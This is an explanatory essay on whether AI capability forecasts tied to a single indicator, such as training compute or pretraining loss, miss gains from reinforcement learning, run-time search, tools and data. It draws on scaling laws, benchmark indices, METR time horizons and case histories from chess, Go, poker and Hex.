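# Do AI capability forecasts anchored on one paradigm miss progress that arrives by other routes?

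## How AI capability forecasts are built and what they are anchored on

Many AI capability forecasts track one quantity, often the amount of computation used in training. It is unclear how often they miss progress that arrives by another route. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after their first stage of training, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's in-house capability index.

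A capability forecast predicts when AI systems will be able to do something, or how capable they will be by a given date. Forecasters can't test future systems, so they project a measurable quantity forward and then translate the projected value into abilities. This quantity is the *anchor indicator*. Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on when AI might transform the economy, used *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. Other forecasters start from parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside a model), spending, or test scores.

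A *route* is a way of raising what AI systems can do, such as larger training runs, better data, reinforcement learning, search, tools, or more computation while the model works on a question. Most anchor indicators reflect progress by some of these routes but not by others. Knowing how developers make a language model helps explain which routes each indicator reflects.

### Where each route enters

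Language models handle text as *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In the first stage of training, *pretraining*, a model adjusts its parameters to better predict each next token in a very large body of text. This produces a *base model*. Developers can get a better base model from a larger training run, with more parameters, more text or both, or from better text. A newsletter from Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, describes a shift from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text aimed at the tasks developers care about. Its author suspects that this shift accounts for much of what researchers call algorithmic progress.

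*Post-training* covers all training after that. In part of it, the model learns to imitate good answers. The part that matters most for forecasting is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, receives a reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to work in the ways that earned rewards. The method suits coding and mathematics because a program can check the result. It works less well where people cannot define success exactly or must wait a long time to see it, such as in deciding what to research next (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). A *reasoning model* has learned through reinforcement learning to work through long intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 are reasoning models, but GPT-4o is not.

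Two more routes to progress open once people use the model. *Inference compute* is the computation a trained model uses while answering or acting, and a developer can raise it by letting the model think longer or try several times. A *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, writes that pretraining gives the model knowledge, post-training lets it access that knowledge, and the scaffold (Raschka's word is "harness") lets it apply the knowledge to a job.

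Reasoning models learn to work through problems at length during post-training, but doing so takes extra inference compute each time. Their gain in capability therefore depends on both stages.

### Input and outcome indicators

An *input indicator* measures what goes into AI, such as training compute or spending. An *outcome indicator*, such as the score on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test problems), measures what AI systems can do. Pretraining loss, which the next part explains, falls between the two because it measures a result of training, but that result is how well a model predicts text, not how well it performs tasks. The table shows which indicators each route affects.

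| Route | Where it enters | Moves training compute? | Moves pretraining loss? | Moves benchmark scores? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger training runs | Pretraining | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Better data | Mostly pretraining | No | Usually | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Post-training | Only if the count includes post-training | No | Yes, on tasks like those in training |
| Longer thinking at run time | Use | No | No | Yes, if the test allows it |
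| Tools and scaffolds | Use | No | No | Yes, if the test supplies them |

Input indicators are attractive to forecasters largely because companies plan data centres and chip orders years ahead, so outsiders can make a rough estimate of the compute available in 2029. Benchmark scores have no comparable advance plans, so forecasters who project them have to assume that the past trend will hold.

### Pretraining loss

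*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model, after its first training stage, predicts text it has not seen. To compute it, a researcher gives the model the beginning of a passage, records the probability the model gave the actual next token, and repeats this for each later token in the passage. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of those probabilities.

Suppose a model gives the correct token probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 in three predictions. The negative logarithms are about 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and their average, about 0.77, is the loss, also called *log-perplexity*. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of 0. A correct token with a probability of only 0.01 would add 4.6 to the sum, so confident mistakes raise the loss sharply. Perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, here about 2.15, so the model's average uncertainty is the same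 as in a choice among 2.15 equally likely tokens.

A model's loss depends on the text used to measure it. Cotra and Denain (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI measured its base models on one fixed set of code from its own codebase. A collection of novels would have given different values. Loss also depends on how a model splits text into tokens, which varies between developers, so the losses of two companies' models are hard to compare directly.

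Researchers still have good reason to watch pretraining loss. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Raschka finds it fascinating how well loss still tracks the performance people perceive in real use. But researchers calculate it without giving the model a problem to solve and before reinforcement learning begins, so it doesn't measure whatever reinforcement learning later adds.

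### Scaling laws and effective compute

A *scaling law* is a regularity that researchers fit to a series of training runs: as compute grows, loss falls along a smooth and flattening curve. A common form is

$$L(C) = E + \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute, *E* is a floor that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *α* are constants that come from the fit. With an illustrative *α* of 0.05, ten times the compute shrinks the part of the loss above the floor by about 11 percent, and the next tenfold increase shrinks what remains by another 11 percent. Developers can fit the curve on small, cheap runs and read off what a large one should achieve. This is the firmest step in a compute-based forecast. It ends at a value of loss, though, and the formula has no term that converts loss into the ability to repair a program or plan an experiment. The forecaster must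 supply that conversion from elsewhere, usually from how earlier models with known losses performed.

The curve also assumes a fixed way of training. When methods improve, a model reaches the same level with less compute. Researchers account for this with *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better methods. If a new model is trained with 4 times the compute of the old one, using methods 3 times as efficient, it has 12 times the effective compute. The related *compute-equivalent gain* measures the benefit of a single technique as a multiple of training compute. If a new scaffold raises a score as much as training with 5 times the compute would, its compute-equivalent gain is 5.

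In principle, then, effective compute can account for progress by any route, since any improvement can be expressed as a multiplier, but the multiplier is hard to measure. The estimates that Epoch AI collected for pretraining range from about 1.1 to 300 times a year, and none of them fully captures post-training, because developers publish too little about how much compute they spend on it. Using a multiplier also assumes that a better method improves efficiency by the same factor at every scale, which can be false. Epoch AI cites an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10<sup>15</sup> operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10<sup>16</sup>. A forecast that assumed the smaller-scale advantage was constant would have underestimated it by a factor of four after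 a thirtyfold increase in compute.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Single benchmarks make poor yardsticks for long trends. Early models all score near zero on a hard one, later models all score near the top, and only the stretch in between carries information. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore joined many benchmarks into one scale, and their method produces the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which Epoch AI keeps up to date. They suppose that the score of model *m* on benchmark *b* follows

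$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here *C<sub>m</sub>* is the model's capability, *D<sub>b</sub>* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α<sub>b</sub>* is how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability (it is unrelated to the *α* in the scaling law). The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent. If *α<sub>b</sub>* is 1, a model one unit above that difficulty scores 73 percent, and one two units above scores 88 percent.

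Ho and colleagues took 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks and searched for the model capabilities and the benchmark difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce them. Two models that were never scored on the same benchmark can still be compared, because other models' scores link their benchmarks. By convention, the paper sets zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark. The published index uses different units.

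Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot capture everything a model can do. Anthropic's Claude models, for example, do better than their fit predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on GeoBench, which uses images as well as text. The spacing between models on the scale also depends on the choice of S-curve, so the ranking of models is more reliable than a claim that one gap is exactly twice another.

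### The time horizon

The *time horizon* is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced it at METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all of them to do with software, from choices that take a person a few seconds (which of these files is a shell script?) to jobs that take many hours. They then timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and estimated the length of the others. Each AI system, which means a model together with a scaffold, attempted every task about eight times. To the results they fitted

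$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

in which *p* is the chance that the system succeeds, *t* is the human time for the task, *β* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and *h* is the horizon. When *t* equals *h* the bracket is zero and the chance is one half. GPT-2, from 2019, came out at 2 seconds and o3 at about 110 minutes.

People easily misread this figure. METR (2026) stresses that it does not measure how long an AI can work by itself. An AI with a two-hour horizon fails half its attempts at two-hour tasks, so one cannot hand it just any task of that length. Kwa and colleagues found horizons four to six times shorter when they required 80 percent success. The estimates are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter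 on tasks that require operating a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks.

A forecaster who extends a trend of steady doublings in time horizon assumes that each doubling is a similar advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption with a more flexible curve, using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks hardly become harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from roughly 2 to 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much easier advance than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. The slope of the trend thus depends partly on the range of task lengths over which models are improving.

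### How an outcome trend absorbs a change of route

Neither of the last two formulas contains training compute, loss or any other input, so gains from any route appear on the same axis. Ho and colleagues present the lack of any assumption about compute as an advantage. In their table, GPT-4o scores 1.77. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI improved over GPT-4o mainly by pretraining a larger model, scores 2.09. At its high-effort setting, o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and longer thinking, scores 2.28. If someone had extended the line of past scores in early 2024, o1's gain would have counted toward the rise they predicted, even if they had never heard of reasoning models.

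Although the trend line is robust, it doesn't show what is causing the progress. Kwa and colleagues had to read transcripts of failed runs to find out what had improved. They counted 12 cases of the model repeating an action that had not worked among 31 failures by a version of GPT-4, and 2 among 32 failures by o1. These counts show how the models' behaviour changed, but not which part of training changed it. The cause of a *trend break*, a lasting change in the slope of a measured trend, is uncertain in the same way. Anthropic's models began to climb the ECI faster in late 2025, and the index can't distinguish between two proposed explanations. Many observers credited AI coding agents with speeding up the company's research, while the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread still active in 2026, suspected that large-scale reinforcement learning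 had merely reached Anthropic later than OpenAI.

An outcome trend includes only the gains its tests can measure. If the tests forbid tools, the trend misses gains from tool use. The choice of scaffold also matters. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* records that METR slightly modified its usual scaffold for o1, so the measurement setup changed a little when the new kind of model appeared.

### Three ways to miss

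Capability forecasts can go wrong by leaving out a variable that turns out to matter. For example, a projection based only on pretraining compute doesn't include the time a model may spend thinking at run time, so it would not have predicted o1 under any parameter settings.

Forecasts can also include the right quantity but get its rate wrong. A forecaster who uses effective compute might assume that methods become 3 times as efficient each year, which is a factor of 27 over three years. If the true rate is 10 times a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess (with a range from 2 to 50), the factor is 1,000. The forecast would then predict progress much too late, even though it accounted for better methods.

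A forecast can also fail because the link between indicator and capability changes, so that a correctly projected number no longer stands for the same abilities. Part of the problem is that forecasters don't know what the link is. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The link can also shift over time. METR points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning. As developers train on such tasks, scores on them may rise faster than usefulness in messier work, and a two-hour horizon in 2026 would then represent less capability than a two-hour horizon did in 2023. This kind of error makes a forecast overestimate AI progress rather than underestimate it.

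One event can look like both an omission and a changed link. Forecasts based on loss left out reinforcement learning, which also changed how much capability went with a given loss. Under a strict test, a surprise counts as a *miss by route* only if the gain came through something the forecast did not represent. The forecaster with the 3-times assumption therefore got a rate wrong, as did anyone who tracked training compute but underestimated how much companies would spend on it. The compute-only forecaster who was surprised by o1 did miss by route.

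Forecasts that extrapolate outcome trends are harder to classify because they don't specify a route to progress. The fairest reading is that such a forecast covers the methods that were driving the trend when it was made. It has missed progress by another route if a method that had contributed almost nothing changes the trend, but not if the existing methods merely speed up. Applying this test therefore requires evidence about what caused the change, not just the score.

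A forecast may also be right about the date for the wrong reason. For example, it might overestimate growth in compute and leave out reinforcement learning. If gains from reinforcement learning make up for the shortfall in compute, the prediction comes true and the omission goes unnoticed until the two errors stop cancelling. Counts of failed forecasts will therefore understate how often forecasters left out a route to progress.

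### What "paradigm" means

Writers on AI use *paradigm* loosely. For judging forecasts, it can mean a recipe for building AI systems together with the quantity that people using the recipe expect to drive progress. In the pretraining paradigm, the recipe is to train larger models on more and better text, and the quantity is compute or the resulting loss.

Whether reasoning models are a new paradigm or an extension of the old one is disputed. OpenAI's chief scientist argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that the many methods of modern AI mostly *harness* an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large corpus. If that is right, reinforcement learning draws out what pretraining has put in, and loss remains the measure to follow over the long run. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz, on his blog Don't Worry About the Vase, interprets OpenAI's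 own loss figures as showing that nearly all of the company's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models.

The two positions are compatible, since o3 could have required a good base model and still have been impossible to predict from that model's quality. Pachocki's argument is about where the ability comes from, but a forecaster needs to know when it will appear. For forecasting, a method that draws out latent ability within a year, while the loss barely changes, counts as a route to progress like any other, even if drawing out that ability is all it does. Forecasts based on loss alone did not account for it.

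## Case histories from chess, Go and poker

Game-playing programs benefited from extra computation during use decades before language models did, so games have the longest record of forecasts about that route to progress. Games also have a clear measure of ability in *Elo ratings*. The difference between two players' ratings gives the stronger player's expected share of the points, about 64 percent for a lead of 100 and 76 percent for a lead of 200.

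### Chess

A traditional chess program picks its move by *look-ahead search*. It lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on to some depth, then scores each final position with a formula, for instance by counting pieces. It works back up the tree from these scores, assuming each side chooses what is best for itself, to value each move it could make now. None of this requires training, and a faster computer plays better because it looks further ahead. According to early estimates collected in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), a program needed about six times the speed to search one level deeper, and each extra level added around 200 Elo points, though less once the program had passed 2,000.

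David Levy, a chess master, bet two AI researchers £500 in 1968 that he would not lose a match to a computer within ten years. He won the bet in 1978 by beating the program CHESS 4.7, as the Computer History Museum's *Levy's Bet* recounts. By his own account in Huffington Post UK's *The Games Computers Play*, he later published an article titled "When will brute force programs beat Kasparov?" and gave 1997 as the answer. Other experts were much less sure, and a 1984 panel could not agree whether a computer would ever defeat the top human player, according to the Computer History Museum's *Endgame*. Deep Blue, a specialised IBM chess computer, beat Garry Kasparov in May 1997, the year Levy had predicted and, judging by his title, by the brute-force route he expected.

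### Go

Plain look-ahead works badly in Go. The first player has 361 possible moves, against 20 in chess, and nobody could write a good formula for scoring a position. *Monte Carlo* evaluation avoids the formula: the program finishes the game many times with random moves and counts how often each side wins. In 2006 Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, joined this idea to a search tree. The method repeats four steps:

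1. **Select.** From the current position, the program follows moves already in its tree. It favours those that have won often but gives some turns to those it has rarely tried.
2. **Expand.** Where the tree ends, it adds a new position.
3. **Simulate.** It plays from there to the end of the game with random or nearly random moves.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record of every position it passed through, which changes the next selection.

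A common selection rule, which appears in the slides of Coulom, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search in Crazy Stone*, gives each move *i* the value

$$\frac{W_i}{N_i} + c\sqrt{\frac{\log t}{N_i}}$$

where *W<sub>i</sub>* is the number of wins, *N<sub>i</sub>* the number of random games through that move, *t* the total for all moves, and *c* a constant that sets how much the program explores. Suppose three moves have won 14 of 15, 4 of 9 and 2 of 6 games. With *c* set to 1, their values are 1.41, 1.06 and 1.09. The first move gets the next game, but the third now ranks above the second, because the program knows less about it. More rounds give a better choice, so a developer can buy strength at run time. In the tests that Grace collected, each doubling of the computation added roughly 100 Elo points, with diminishing returns.

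The Monte Carlo route had been visible for some time. Coulom's *The Monte Carlo Revolution in Go* lists a first Monte Carlo program in 1993, which was "not taken seriously", and then victories over conventional programs in 2006 and 2007.

DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks. One network, trained on strong players' games, proposed moves to search, and another estimated who was winning. AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in late 2015, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. When it ran on many machines, AlphaGo won 77 percent of its games against the single-machine version, with no further training.

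Several people had predicted when such a win would come. Levy expected a program of world-champion strength around 2035. Two other estimates appear in a May 2014 *Wired* article on "the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win". Oremus (2016) looked back on that article less than two years later in *A Computer Has Beaten a Human Champion at Go. What Next?*

| Forecaster | Made | Expected date | Actual date | Error |
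|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, world-champion strength | After 1994 | About 2035 | 2016 | 19 years too late |
| Feng-Hsiung Hsu, Deep Blue's chief engineer, top human strength | 2007 | About 2017 | 2016 | 1 year too late |
| Coulom, win without a handicap | 2014 | About 2024 | 2015 | 8 to 9 years too late |

Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reported that experts thought Lee might still win, even after the Fan Hui match and only weeks before his own.

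Levy's forecast is a clear case of missing progress that came by another route. He had reasoned that strong Go players cannot explain why a move is good, so programmers could not extract their knowledge and write it into a program. A network can learn from the games themselves without that explanation. Coulom's case is less clear, because "maybe ten years" is a guess without a stated mechanism, and he added that he did not like to make predictions. Hsu was almost right about the date but expected the wrong route. He favoured chess-style search and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant role in beating the best humans.

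A simple trend would have predicted progress in Go about as well as Hsu did. The weaker player in Go may start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and Grace found that programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades, a period that includes the arrival of Monte Carlo tree search. Progress was uneven. In one series of challenge matches, the handicap at which programs could win fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year and did not change in another three. By mid-2012 the program Zen was roughly five stones short of the best professionals. A forecaster who knew nothing about neural networks could have extended the trend of one stone a year and predicted that programs would catch up in about 2017.

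### Poker

Poker players can't see each other's cards, which makes search harder. The right play with one hand depends on what the player would have done with other hands, so a program can't work out the rest of the game in isolation. Researchers therefore computed a whole strategy in advance. The two-player no-limit version of Texas hold'em has 10<sup>161</sup> decision points, too many to solve, so they grouped similar situations into *buckets* and solved the smaller game. More buckets made a program stronger, much as more parameters do for a language model. In the Stanford CS25 lecture *Strategic Games*, Noam Brown, who built several of these programs, recalls training them for up to two months on thousands of processors. Once trained, they acted almost instantly at the table. His team's 2015 entry, Claudico, lost to four professionals.

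During a hand, its successor, Libratus, computed a more detailed strategy for the rest of that hand, under constraints meant to keep the new strategy consistent with the overall plan. In January 2017 it beat four top professionals by about 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet used as the unit of account).

In *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm (2017) measured how much search improved play in three smaller versions of poker. They used *exploitability*, the amount a perfect opponent could win, in thousandths of a big blind per hand; lower is better. The last column of the table, calculated from their results, shows how many times more buckets would match the gain from search, based on a straight line through the two no-search values on logarithmic scales.

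| Game | 200 buckets, no search | Most buckets, no search | 200 buckets with search | Increase in buckets that would match search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small flop hold'em | 88.7 | 9.1 (30,000) | 9.6 | About 140 times |
| Large flop hold'em | 283.7 | 41.4 (30,000) | 49.1 | About 100 times |
| Turn hold'em | 684.6 | 345.5 (20,000) | 113.3 | About 180,000 times |

Brown says in the lecture that search helped as much as making the model about 100,000 times larger would have. That fits the turn game, where a hundredfold increase in buckets only halved exploitability, but it extrapolates a thousand times beyond anything the team measured. The figures of 100 and 140 are much more reliable because they lie within the measured range. A very large multiple can mean that search is powerful or that scaling had almost stopped helping, and both were true in the turn game.

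Brown makes the same comparison for Go. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, rates about 5,200 Elo with search and 3,000 without it, while superhuman play begins at around 3,600. If each doubling of model size and training adds 120 points, closing a gap of 2,000 points without search would take about 17 doublings, or scaling up by a factor of about 100,000. Closing the full gap of 2,200 would take a factor of more than 300,000. Both estimates depend on each doubling continuing to add 120 points across the whole gap.

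Poker researchers neglected search even though they knew it had worked in chess and Go. Brown (2026), in *RL for LLMs*, gives several reasons, including that search slowed experiments and that most people would have guessed its benefit was tenfold. The most useful reason for forecasters is that the field's annual competition capped the computing resources a program could use during play. Search could therefore hardly affect the results, and the event became what Brown calls "a competition of scaling models". A forecast that extended the trend in those results would have missed the progress that came from search.

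Later programs needed far less hardware. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown, Sandholm and Amos describe a program that searches only a few moves ahead instead of to the end of the hand. It beat two earlier top programs using a four-core processor. In 2019 their approach led to Pluribus, which beat professionals at six-player poker after training that cost under $150. Brown thinks Pluribus could have been built twenty years earlier if people had known how. Forecasters could not have predicted its date from training budgets. In February 2023, more than a year before o1, Brown said in Imbue's *Noam Brown, FAIR* (2023) that a general way to use run-time computation in language models could bring "huge, huge gains", though he gave no date.

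### An exchange rate from Hex

The poker and Go multiples compare search with no search. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured how training compute trades off against search compute across a range of both. It used Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Jones trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero, a method in which a program learns by playing itself and uses tree search to improve on its network's choices. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024, and the boards from 3×3 to 9×9. Jones saved 2,800 snapshots during training, rated them by playing them against one another, and anchored the ratings to a program that plays perfectly on small boards. The training took only about 500 hours on graphics cards.

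Strength rose by about 500 Elo points for each tenfold increase in training compute until it neared perfect play. Results on small boards also predicted those on larger ones. Then, at Jared Kaplan's suggestion, Jones took snapshots trained on the 9×9 board and varied the size of the search tree at play time from 1 position to 512. For the same strength, each tenfold increase in training compute replaced about a fifteenfold increase in run-time compute. In symbols, with *T* for training compute and *R* for run-time compute,

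$$\log_{10} R \approx \text{constant} - 1.18\,\log_{10} T$$

so a developer who halves the training compute must spend about 2.3 times as much on each move. At this rate, going from a tree of 1 position to one of 512 is worth roughly 200 times the training compute. Jones had expected run-time computation to be much the cheaper of the two. The explanation he offers is that a search has to find a good move in one position, whereas training has to prepare the network for all of them.

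By 2021, three years before OpenAI released o1, a forecaster could have estimated the gains from run-time computation in Hex. That estimate was hard to apply to language models, because a Hex program can simulate every consequence of a move exactly and determine for certain who won, and no comparable procedure existed for writing an essay or repairing software. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found similar regularities between training compute and strength in Connect Four and Pentago, but those games are just as easy to simulate. The Hex result was good evidence that forecasts should include a term for run-time computation, but it was poor evidence about the size of that term and no evidence about when somebody would find a general method.

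### Selection, hindsight and failed routes

AlphaGo and Libratus are famous because they surprised people, so they can't show how often forecasts miss. Grace's data on Boolean satisfiability give an idea of how much selection matters. The problem is to determine whether some assignment of true and false values makes a logical formula true. Solvers improved by 5 to 15 percent a year in the field's regular competitions, but a researcher who chose examples to illustrate progress reported one problem whose solving time fell from 1,805 seconds in 1994 to 0.11 seconds in 1996. Grace therefore trusts contests set up in advance more than examples picked afterwards.

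Chess ratings show steadier progress than the stories about chess AI suggest. The best programs gained about 50 Elo points a year for four decades, and hardware accounted for roughly half of the gain. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* searched the ratings from 1984 to 2018 and found no sudden jump equal to ten or more years of progress at the previous rate. The most notable jump, in 2008, equalled four years of progress and came when the rating list introduced faster computers and a much stronger program at about the same time. The record is smooth partly because the list tests programs on standard hardware, which excludes special machines such as Deep Blue. Even so, it is evidence against the idea that every change of method produces a sudden jump.

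Hindsight bias, the tendency to overrate how predictable an event was once it has happened, affects the argument that forecasters missed available evidence. In 1993 the Monte Carlo program was one weak program among many experiments, most of the others led nowhere, and it looks like an obvious warning only in retrospect. The one-stone-a-year projection for Go has the same problem, because it is easy to pick the right trend line when the answer is known.

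Some routes to AI that governments and experts expected to succeed have failed. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year programme to build parallel computers that would reason by formal logic. Britain and the United States responded by starting large computing programmes of their own. The Japanese engineers built working prototypes, but cheaper general-purpose machines overtook them, and the project did not lead to the intelligent computers its planners had hoped for. A forecaster in 1982 who left this route out would have been more accurate than one who gave it full credit. Histories of successful surprises leave out such failures, so they make adding routes to a forecast look safer than it is.

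## Experiments on inference compute, tools and training data

Jones's exchange rate between training and run-time compute applies only to Hex. For language models, the closest evidence comes from experiments that hold the model or its training compute fixed and vary how long the model works on a question, which tools it has, or what text it was trained on.

### Measuring a technique in training compute

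*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) collects published results on "post-training enhancements". The term covers prompts and scaffolds, which need no training, as well as post-training itself. The paper sorts the enhancements into five types, and the table gives one example of each.

| Type | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost per answer |
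|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, a model that learned to call a calculator, a search engine and other programs | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Chain of thought, in which the prompt shows worked reasoning | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | 80 times |
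| Choosing a solution | A verifier that picks the best of 100 attempts | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Data | Tuning a small model on a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of benchmarks | 2.5% | Unchanged |

To calculate the compute-equivalent gain of a technique, a researcher would ideally follow four steps:

1. Train a model as efficiently as possible with compute *C* and measure its score.
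2. Add the technique and measure the new, higher score.
3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute a model without the technique would need to reach that higher score.
4. Divide *C′* by *C*.

The verifier in the table was tested on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. Researchers had a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters attempt 7,500 practice problems 100 times each. They then trained a copy of the model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were correct. In the test, the original model wrote 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one the verifier rated highest. It outscored a version with 175 billion parameters that had trained on correct solutions but had no verifier. Both versions were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so their training compute was proportional to their size, and Davidson and colleagues put the ratio at 26. Since the larger model still scored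 lower, the verifier's gain is equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

Training the verifier was a one-off step that used 750,000 solutions of about 200 tokens each, or 150 million tokens, which is 0.05 percent of 300 billion. Writing and rating 100 solutions takes about 200 times the computation of one answer from the small model, whereas one answer from the large model takes about 26 times. The verifier therefore saves a great deal of training compute, but each answer takes about eight times as much computation as one from the large model.

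When the published results don't include a suitable larger model for comparison, Davidson and colleagues fit a line to the scores they have. A later verifier, trained on human judgements of each reasoning step, scored 8 points higher than one trained only on final answers. In the same study, increasing pretraining compute about 200-fold raised scores by 20 points. If scores rise in proportion to the logarithm of compute, an 8-point gain is equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by 200<sup>8/20</sup>, or about 8.

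Most of the techniques in the survey came out above 5 and some above 20, with one-off compute requirements typically below 1 percent of training compute. Epoch AI's summary of the work gives a typical range of 5 to 30. These gains are large for a forecaster who assumed that only a bigger training run could produce a big improvement. However, the estimates are uncertain, and several of their weaknesses bias them in the same direction.

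These techniques help much more on some tasks than on others. Toolformer beat a model with 20 times its training compute on factual questions but showed no significant improvement in translation, although it could call a translation program. Letting a model look up similar text while predicting the next token matched the effect of 43 times the compute on one collection of text and had almost no effect on two others. More training compute usually helps with nearly everything, so a technique that matches a 20-fold increase in compute on one benchmark is much less useful overall than the increase itself.

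A large multiple can also mean that the alternative was poor, as in the turn game in poker. Davidson and colleagues point out that PaLM, the 540-billion-parameter Google model behind their figure for chain of thought, was trained on too little text for its size. Better use of the same compute would have raised its score and lowered the multiple. They found much smaller gains from chain of thought with newer models. They ran no experiments of their own, and researchers who publish a technique tend to choose benchmarks on which it does well.

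The straight-line method also risks extrapolating far beyond any tested model. It gives a gain of 1.2 million on one benchmark for Minerva, a Google model tuned on mathematical papers, when combined with majority voting. Davidson and colleagues regard some of their Minerva estimates as implausibly high.

Forecasters also cannot safely multiply the gains from different techniques. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish when several techniques help with the same task, but they had too little data to measure this. Yet the survey's figure of 3,900 for OpenAI's InstructGPT comes from multiplying a gain of 30 from one stage of tuning by a gain of 130 from the next.

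SaferAI, an organisation that works on risk assessment, tried to turn the survey into a forecast by estimating how quickly these gains grow. Its researchers obtained only very rough rates and concluded that the data were insufficient. They wanted experiments on how well techniques combine, and direct tests of dangerous capabilities instead of an average over tasks. Compute-equivalent gains are useful for showing that a route matters, but they are a poor basis for projections.

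### Chain of thought and majority voting

The first big gains from inference compute in language models came without any change to the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) put eight solved problems in the prompt and wrote out the reasoning for each, so that the model would reason the same way before answering. This raised the largest PaLM model's accuracy on GSM8K from 17.9 percent to 56.9 percent.

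Wei and colleagues tested whether chains of thought helped only by giving the model more computation, since each extra token is another pass through the network. LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5 percent with ordinary prompting and 14.3 percent with chains of thought. It scored 6.4 percent when the prompt made it write a row of dots before answering, and 6.1 percent when it gave its reasoning after the answer. The dots were an imperfect control, because they matched the length of an equation rather than a full chain. Still, the result suggests that the content of the intermediate steps mattered, and that a forecaster who tracked only the number of operations per answer would have missed what made the steps useful.

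Two months later, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) tested majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They had the model write 40 separate chains of thought, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5 to 74.4 percent.

If a model answers a question correctly 60 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, a vote among 3 samples is right 65 percent of the time. A vote among 41 is right about 90 percent of the time. The correct answer can also win without a majority. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30 percent of the time but whose wrong answers vary. With 40 samples, the correct answer gets about 12 votes, and if the errors spread evenly over ten wrong answers, each gets about 3.

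The same arithmetic explains why the gains level off, at around 40 samples according to the guide. Voting finds the model's most likely answer. Once there are enough samples to identify it, more samples don't change the result, and on questions where the most likely answer is wrong, voting makes a wrong final answer more likely. Voting also requires answers that can match exactly, such as numbers, so it doesn't work for essays.

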